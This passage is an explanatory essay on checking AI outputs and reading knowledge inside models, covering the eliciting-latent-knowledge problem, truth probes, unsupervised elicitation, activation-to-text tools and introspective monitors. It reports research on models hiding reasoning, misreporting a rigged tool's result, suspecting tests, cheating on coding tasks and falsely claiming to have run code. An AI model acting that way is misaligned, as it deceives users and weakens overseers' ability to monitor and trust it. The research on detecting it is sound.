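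Treating a solved problem as a sign of understanding raises the same worry as any other proxy score. For most of the twentieth century, a solution to a hard problem was good evidence that somebody understood it, because there was no other way to solve it. Once a model can produce the proof, the solution is much weaker evidence that anyone understands the problem.

The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, have changed their rules for 2027 for this reason. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may submit at most five papers, submissions are public, and each one needs a video of an author explaining the work. The conference still received 1,665 submissions, roughly double the usual number. A video is a weaker test than the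 comprehension audits proposed for AI laboratories, because an author can rehearse a script but can't prepare for every question an auditor might ask.

There is a reasonable case on the other side. Doron Zeilberger, a mathematician who has long credited his computer as a co-author, has argued for decades that his colleagues overvalue proofs that people can read. Knowing that a statement is true is useful in itself, because others can build on it and stop trying to refute it. Bastounis and colleagues accept this point, although they share the medallists' concern. Many mathematicians already use theorems whose proofs they have never read, including the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof is thousands of pages long.

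People can also come to understand a proof after a model has produced it. Alman and Vassilevska Williams started from a model's proof and produced a simpler one, which is the kind of work the medallists want people to do. Whether this becomes normal depends on how many people have the time and incentive to do it. Two leading specialists worked through this one result, while OpenAI released more than 700 papers in one month.

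A faithful formal proof is enough for a user who only needs to know whether a theorem is true. Understanding the proof matters to a user who wants to adapt the argument or judge whether it extends to a slightly different case, because the kernel checked only the exact statement it was given.

### Claims that only an experiment can test

No proof can show that a drug works or that a gene causes a disease. Kosmos, an AI research system from Edison Scientific, makes claims of this kind. Given a dataset and a goal, it spends up to twelve hours analysing the data, reading papers and forming hypotheses, then writes a report in which every statement cites code or a publication.

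Mitchener and colleagues, who developed Kosmos, described a test of it in *Kosmos: An AI Scientist for Autonomous Discovery* (November 2025). Independent scientists judged 102 statements from its reports and found 79.4 percent accurate. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of statement | Judged accurate | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
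| Claim about the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining several findings | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |

The statements that scientists could check most directly, by rerunning an analysis or looking up a paper, were the most accurate. No comparable procedure exists for an interpretation such as "this protein probably drives the disease". A report's new claims are in its interpretations, so the overall figure of 79.4 percent overstates the accuracy of the statements a reader would most want to rely on. The sample had only 19 interpretations, so their true accuracy rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 77 percent.

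"Accurate" here is also weaker than "true". Rerunning an analysis confirms that the numbers follow from the dataset, but it also reproduces any bias in the dataset. In Eigner and colleagues' terms, the rerun checks the verdict on the artefact, but not whether the artefact supports the claim.

Mitchener and colleagues also described seven discoveries made with Kosmos. Three matched findings in preprints or unpublished manuscripts that Kosmos hadn't accessed during the run. As in *First Proof*, people already had the answers and the system reached them separately. Such a match is better evidence than a favourable review of the report, though Kosmos and the human teams could still share a mistake if they worked from the same data. The other four discoveries were new, and an independent experiment is the natural next test for them.

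The validator formula shows how much an experiment raises precision. As an invented example, suppose 10 percent of a system's hypotheses are true, and an experiment gives a positive result for 80 percent of the true ones and 5 percent of the false ones. Out of 1,000 hypotheses, 80 true and 45 false ones pass, for a precision of 64 percent. If an independent laboratory repeats the 125 positive experiments with new samples, about 64 true and 2 false ones pass again, and the precision rises to about 97 percent. The calculation assumes that the two laboratories' errors are independent. If both used a contaminated reagent from the same supplier, most of the gain would be lost.

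Laboratories can't test everything models now suggest. In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, from September 2026, Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking. These figures are the scientists' own impressions, and a backlog can grow for other reasons, such as funding cuts.

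A laboratory with more hypotheses than it can test can use a model's ranking to choose among them. It should also test a few picked at random from the rest, just as the lawyer reads some of the rejected answers.

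## Recovering knowledge from inside a model

A lawyer, a proof assistant or a laboratory can test only what a model has written, but the model may hold information that never reaches its answer. It might internally represent a contract clause as void and still write that the clause is probably enforceable, because training rewarded answers that readers liked. It might also track a pattern for which people have no concept. Reading this information directly would help with questions nobody can answer, but even a perfect reading would show only what the model represents as true, which could be wrong.

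### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain the problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault. It considers sequences of actions that are too complicated for people to follow, predicts what the camera will show after each one, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. If a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the video looks just as good. The part of the system that predicts the video must have registered the swap in some form to predict the video correctly. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the system to report such facts honestly.

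The obvious approach is to train a reporter, an extra component that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People supply the answers in simple cases, where they are sure what happened, and hope the reporter's answers will also be true when they are unsure. But two very different reporters would both answer every training question correctly.

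| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guards stop the thief | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond openly | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| The thief leaves a convincing fake | Diamond | No | Yes |

The direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in the room, the translator looks for the diamond among those points. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only in the third case, which people can't label correctly. If people mislabel even a few training cases, the simulator fits the data better because it reproduces their mistakes. A reporter trained on contracts labelled by lawyers could likewise learn to predict lawyers' opinions, including any mistakes they share.

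Christiano and colleagues consider several remedies and find a way for each to fail. In one, a person could operate the vault, try to fool an observer, and then label what really happened. Suppose the operator exploits one of a hundred software flaws and the observer thinks of only three others. A reporter that imitates this observer will get some answers wrong. But a reporter that imitates an unusually thorough observer, who checks all hundred flaws, will match the labels and still miss tampering that no person could think of.

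The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses another idea, rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, because the simulator's answer is yes whether the diamond is real or fake. But a simulator could also earn that reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among situations that fit the video.

These objections are thought experiments, and Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe even one plausible case in which it fails. Ordinary training might well produce a translator, but a reporter's good record on questions people can check is no evidence about whether it is one.

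### A truth probe trained without labels

If human labels are the problem, one response is to do without them and look for something inside the model that behaves as truth must. Burns, Ye and colleagues tried this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search, trains a truth probe to read a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text). It works like this:

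1. Write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". Exactly one version is correct.
2. Run the model on both versions and record its activations.
3. Rescale the "Yes" activations and the "No" activations separately, so that each set has the same average and spread. Otherwise the probe could simply learn which word came last.
4. Train the probe to assign each version a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No", by minimising the average of

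loss = (*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises uncertainty, since a probe that always output 0.5 would satisfy the first term perfectly. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04, or 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so the method needs no labels. However, a probe with every answer reversed has the same loss, so the user needs other information, such as a few known answers, to tell whether the answers are reversed.

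Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probes were about 4 percentage points more accurate on average than the models' own answers. They also stayed accurate when Burns and colleagues used prompts that led the models to answer wrongly.

Features other than truth can also satisfy the formula, just as consistent written answers can be false. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove that a probe can achieve a perfect loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. One such feature is whether a contract is long, which could also give a prompt a perfect mutual-information score. A probe that gives *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 for every long contract, and the reverse for the rest, has a loss of zero.

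This also happened in their experiments. When they added one of two irrelevant words to the end of each film review, the probe tended to learn which word was there instead of whether the review was positive. When the text included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probe tended to learn her opinion. The second probe resembles the human simulator, because a person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

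### What probes can do with labels

Probes do better when their training includes correct answers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes on the middle layers usually recovered the right answer anyway. The best method used labelled pairs of statements and closed 89 percent of the gap in AUROC between prompts the models answered truthfully and prompts they didn't. It closed 75 percent on questions harder than those used to train the probe.

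That is encouraging, but the test suited the method because the researchers had planted the errors in models that could otherwise answer the questions correctly. When a model repeats a repealed rule because it never learned of the repeal, there may be no correct answer in it to recover.

Probes also transfer poorly. Gorbett and colleagues cite earlier findings that probes trained with labels often fail on negated statements, and that a truth probe trained on one task may not work on another. Their own detectors, trained to identify false claims that two models accepted, had the same problem. The best had an AUROC of 0.82 on the kinds of claims it was trained on, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on unfamiliar datasets. Their truth probes were more accurate than the models' written verdicts, though different models' probes still shared errors. A firm that trained a probe on liability caps would need new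 labels before trusting it on data-protection clauses.

### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) extracts a model's knowledge without reading its activations or using any correct answers. The method searches for a set of labels that make sense together from the model's point of view. If the model sees all the other labelled examples, it should be able to predict each remaining label. The search maximises

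score = *α* × Σ log P(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions,

where *x*ᵢ is an example, *y*ᵢ is its label and *α* sets the balance between the two parts. The sum measures what Wen and colleagues call mutual predictability. Without the second part, the search could label everything "true", which would make every label easy to predict. Counting contradictions discourages this, because two different answers to the same arithmetic problem can't both be right.

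The search starts from a few random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the new labels if the score rises. It may also keep them if the score falls, with a probability that shrinks as the search continues, so that it can recover from bad early guesses. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

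This method worked about as well as fine-tuning on correct labels for judging maths solutions and for questions about common misconceptions. It worked better than training on crowd workers' labels for choosing the better of two chatbot replies. The most relevant test was guessing a blogger's gender from a post. People get this right only about 60 percent of the time, so their labels are poor training material. The model reached about 80 percent without those labels, about the same as when it was trained on the correct ones.

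The method fails if the wanted concept isn't salient to the model, meaning the model wouldn't naturally use it to sort the examples. Wen and colleagues showed this with an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. The search did no better than chance because nothing pointed it to that rule over any other. For the firm's contracts, the labels might capture "this looks like a standard clause" instead of "a court would enforce this", and the user couldn't easily tell which. A widespread misconception could also score well, because labels based on the same repealed rule predict one another. Long contracts are a poor match for the method because many examples have to fit into one prompt.

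An earlier line of work, weak-to-strong training, still used labels but accepted that they would be unreliable. In 2023, OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, as a stand-in for people supervising a system that knows more than they do. GPT-4 outperformed its supervisor. On language tasks it came close to GPT-3.5 when the training favored its own confident answers over the labels, but the gains were much smaller on predicting which chatbot responses people prefer. The stronger model can also learn to copy its supervisor's mistakes, as the human simulator does. According to Gorbett and colleagues, later research found that the method works less well when the two models' outputs are similar. It is still useful for comparing ways to train models, but a user can't check a particular answer with it.

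### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knew

All these methods look for answers to questions that people can already ask. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for knowledge that people might have no concept for. They studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program (not a language model) that learned chess only by playing against itself. Its training included no human games, so its chess concepts would not necessarily match human ones.

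To extract a concept, they compared AlphaZero's activations along its preferred line of play in a position with those along a clearly worse line. They then looked for a direction in the activations, a weighted combination of their values, that consistently scored higher for the preferred lines. This gave them many candidates, which they filtered in two ways.

The researchers filtered the concepts for novelty and teachability. They counted a concept as novel if activations from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct it better than activations from human games could. To test teachability, they took an early version of AlphaZero that usually chose different moves from the finished one in positions where the concept mattered. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. If it improved on the positions it hadn't seen, the concept was something another player could learn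 from examples.

Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four scored higher on the new puzzles than on the first set, although their gains varied a good deal.

With only a dozen or so puzzles per stage, one extra solution raises a player's score by about eight percentage points. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's calculations, so practice or slightly easier puzzles could explain part of the improvement. The scoring treated AlphaZero's choice as correct, which is reasonable for a program far stronger than any person, and players can test a doubtful move by playing on. A new legal or medical concept from a language model couldn't be checked that way. The filter also removed any idea that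 the student program couldn't learn, so the study provides little evidence about knowledge that is hard to teach.

Still, it is a rare example of people apparently learning a concept that had existed only inside a machine. The grandmasters learned it from worked examples, without anyone having to put it into words.

### Turning internal activity into text

Words would be far more convenient, and researchers can now produce them, with some errors. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models as a pair. One receives an activation *h* and writes a short description of it. The other sees only the description and produces a reconstruction *ĥ*. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction accurate, and the researchers report the result as

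fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²),

where *h̄* is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0 and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Like contrast-consistent search, this method uses no labels, and something other than the truth could satisfy its objective. The two models might develop a private code that reads like English but means something else. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

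In one case, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to use a code tool to calculate a sum. The correct answer was 491, but they had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own figure, and a separate analysis of the model's internals supported this. Someone who read only the reply would wrongly think the correct answer came from the tool.

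The descriptions also contain invented claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific source that the text never mentions. General themes are right more often than details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Researchers could establish this by checking the descriptions against the original text, but they have no equivalent reference for checking a claim about what the model believes.

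Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an indirect test to measure whether a model suspects it is being tested. They changed things that should raise or lower the suspicion, such as how realistic a prompt looked, and the descriptions of the model's activations generally changed in the expected direction. This supports using the descriptions to compare situations, but a measurement of 20 percent doesn't mean that the model suspects a test 20 percent of the time. Covering every token also becomes impractical for texts longer than about ten thousand tokens, because each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe.

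Simpler tools need less computation but reveal less. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved Jacobian lens, which uses one fixed calculation per layer to list the concepts a model represents there. In their preliminary results, it picks out the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions.

### Training a model to report on itself

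Another approach gives the model a second role, used only to describe the first. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trained the open model Qwen3.6-27B to act as an "observer" that answers questions about what the assistant did or would do. The researchers checked its training answers against the assistant's actual behaviour. For example, they secretly instructed the assistant to adopt a persona, and the observer had to infer this from the reply. The observer uses the same weights as the assistant, so it has access to the computation behind the reply as well as the text.

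They tested it on kinds of misbehaviour that weren't in its training, such as changing an ethical judgement to please the user, cheating on a coding task, and falsely claiming to have run code.

| Method | Average AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant with general honesty training | 0.864 |
| Another model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| A model trained to answer questions about activations | 0.796 |
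| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 |
| Two larger models with the observer's training data but not the assistant's weights | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The last row suggests that access to the assistant's weights matters, because the larger models learned from the same examples and did much worse. The observer wasn't best on every test, and the coding test had only 40 cases. Letting the observer reason before answering lowered its average to 0.823, about the same as a strong outside model reading the transcript. The researchers describe the method as a complement to other monitoring.

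These tests measure whether a model's account fits its behaviour and what it would otherwise have said, so even an excellent observer wouldn't flag a sincere mistake about the law.

Developers want such tools because written reasoning may be becoming a poorer guide to what models do. Lindsey (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team has therefore moved away from trying to explain models completely and towards work that can improve safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Tools that turn activations into text are now the basis of monitors Anthropic runs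 on its products, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

### What is left for an API user

An API user can't do any of this with a commercial model, because the provider doesn't share the weights and activations. Even the search for mutually predictable labels requires token probabilities, which many providers withhold. A firm could run an open model on its own machines, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained description tools for several open models. But those tools would describe the open model's representations, which may differ from the commercial model's.

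Liu and colleagues propose writing the knowledge down instead. They argue that much of a model's skill lies in habits of judgement not documented in any source, and that people should turn these into records that state a claim, the evidence for it, its limits and who has checked it. They have no experiments to support the proposal, but the owner can try a small version by asking the model to state the rule it applied, when the rule holds and what would change the conclusion. A lawyer can approve or correct that rule once, and the firm can reuse it on later contracts.

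Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a model's explanation often doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. That matters less here, because the lawyer is judging whether the written rule is good law, which doesn't depend on whether the model used it.
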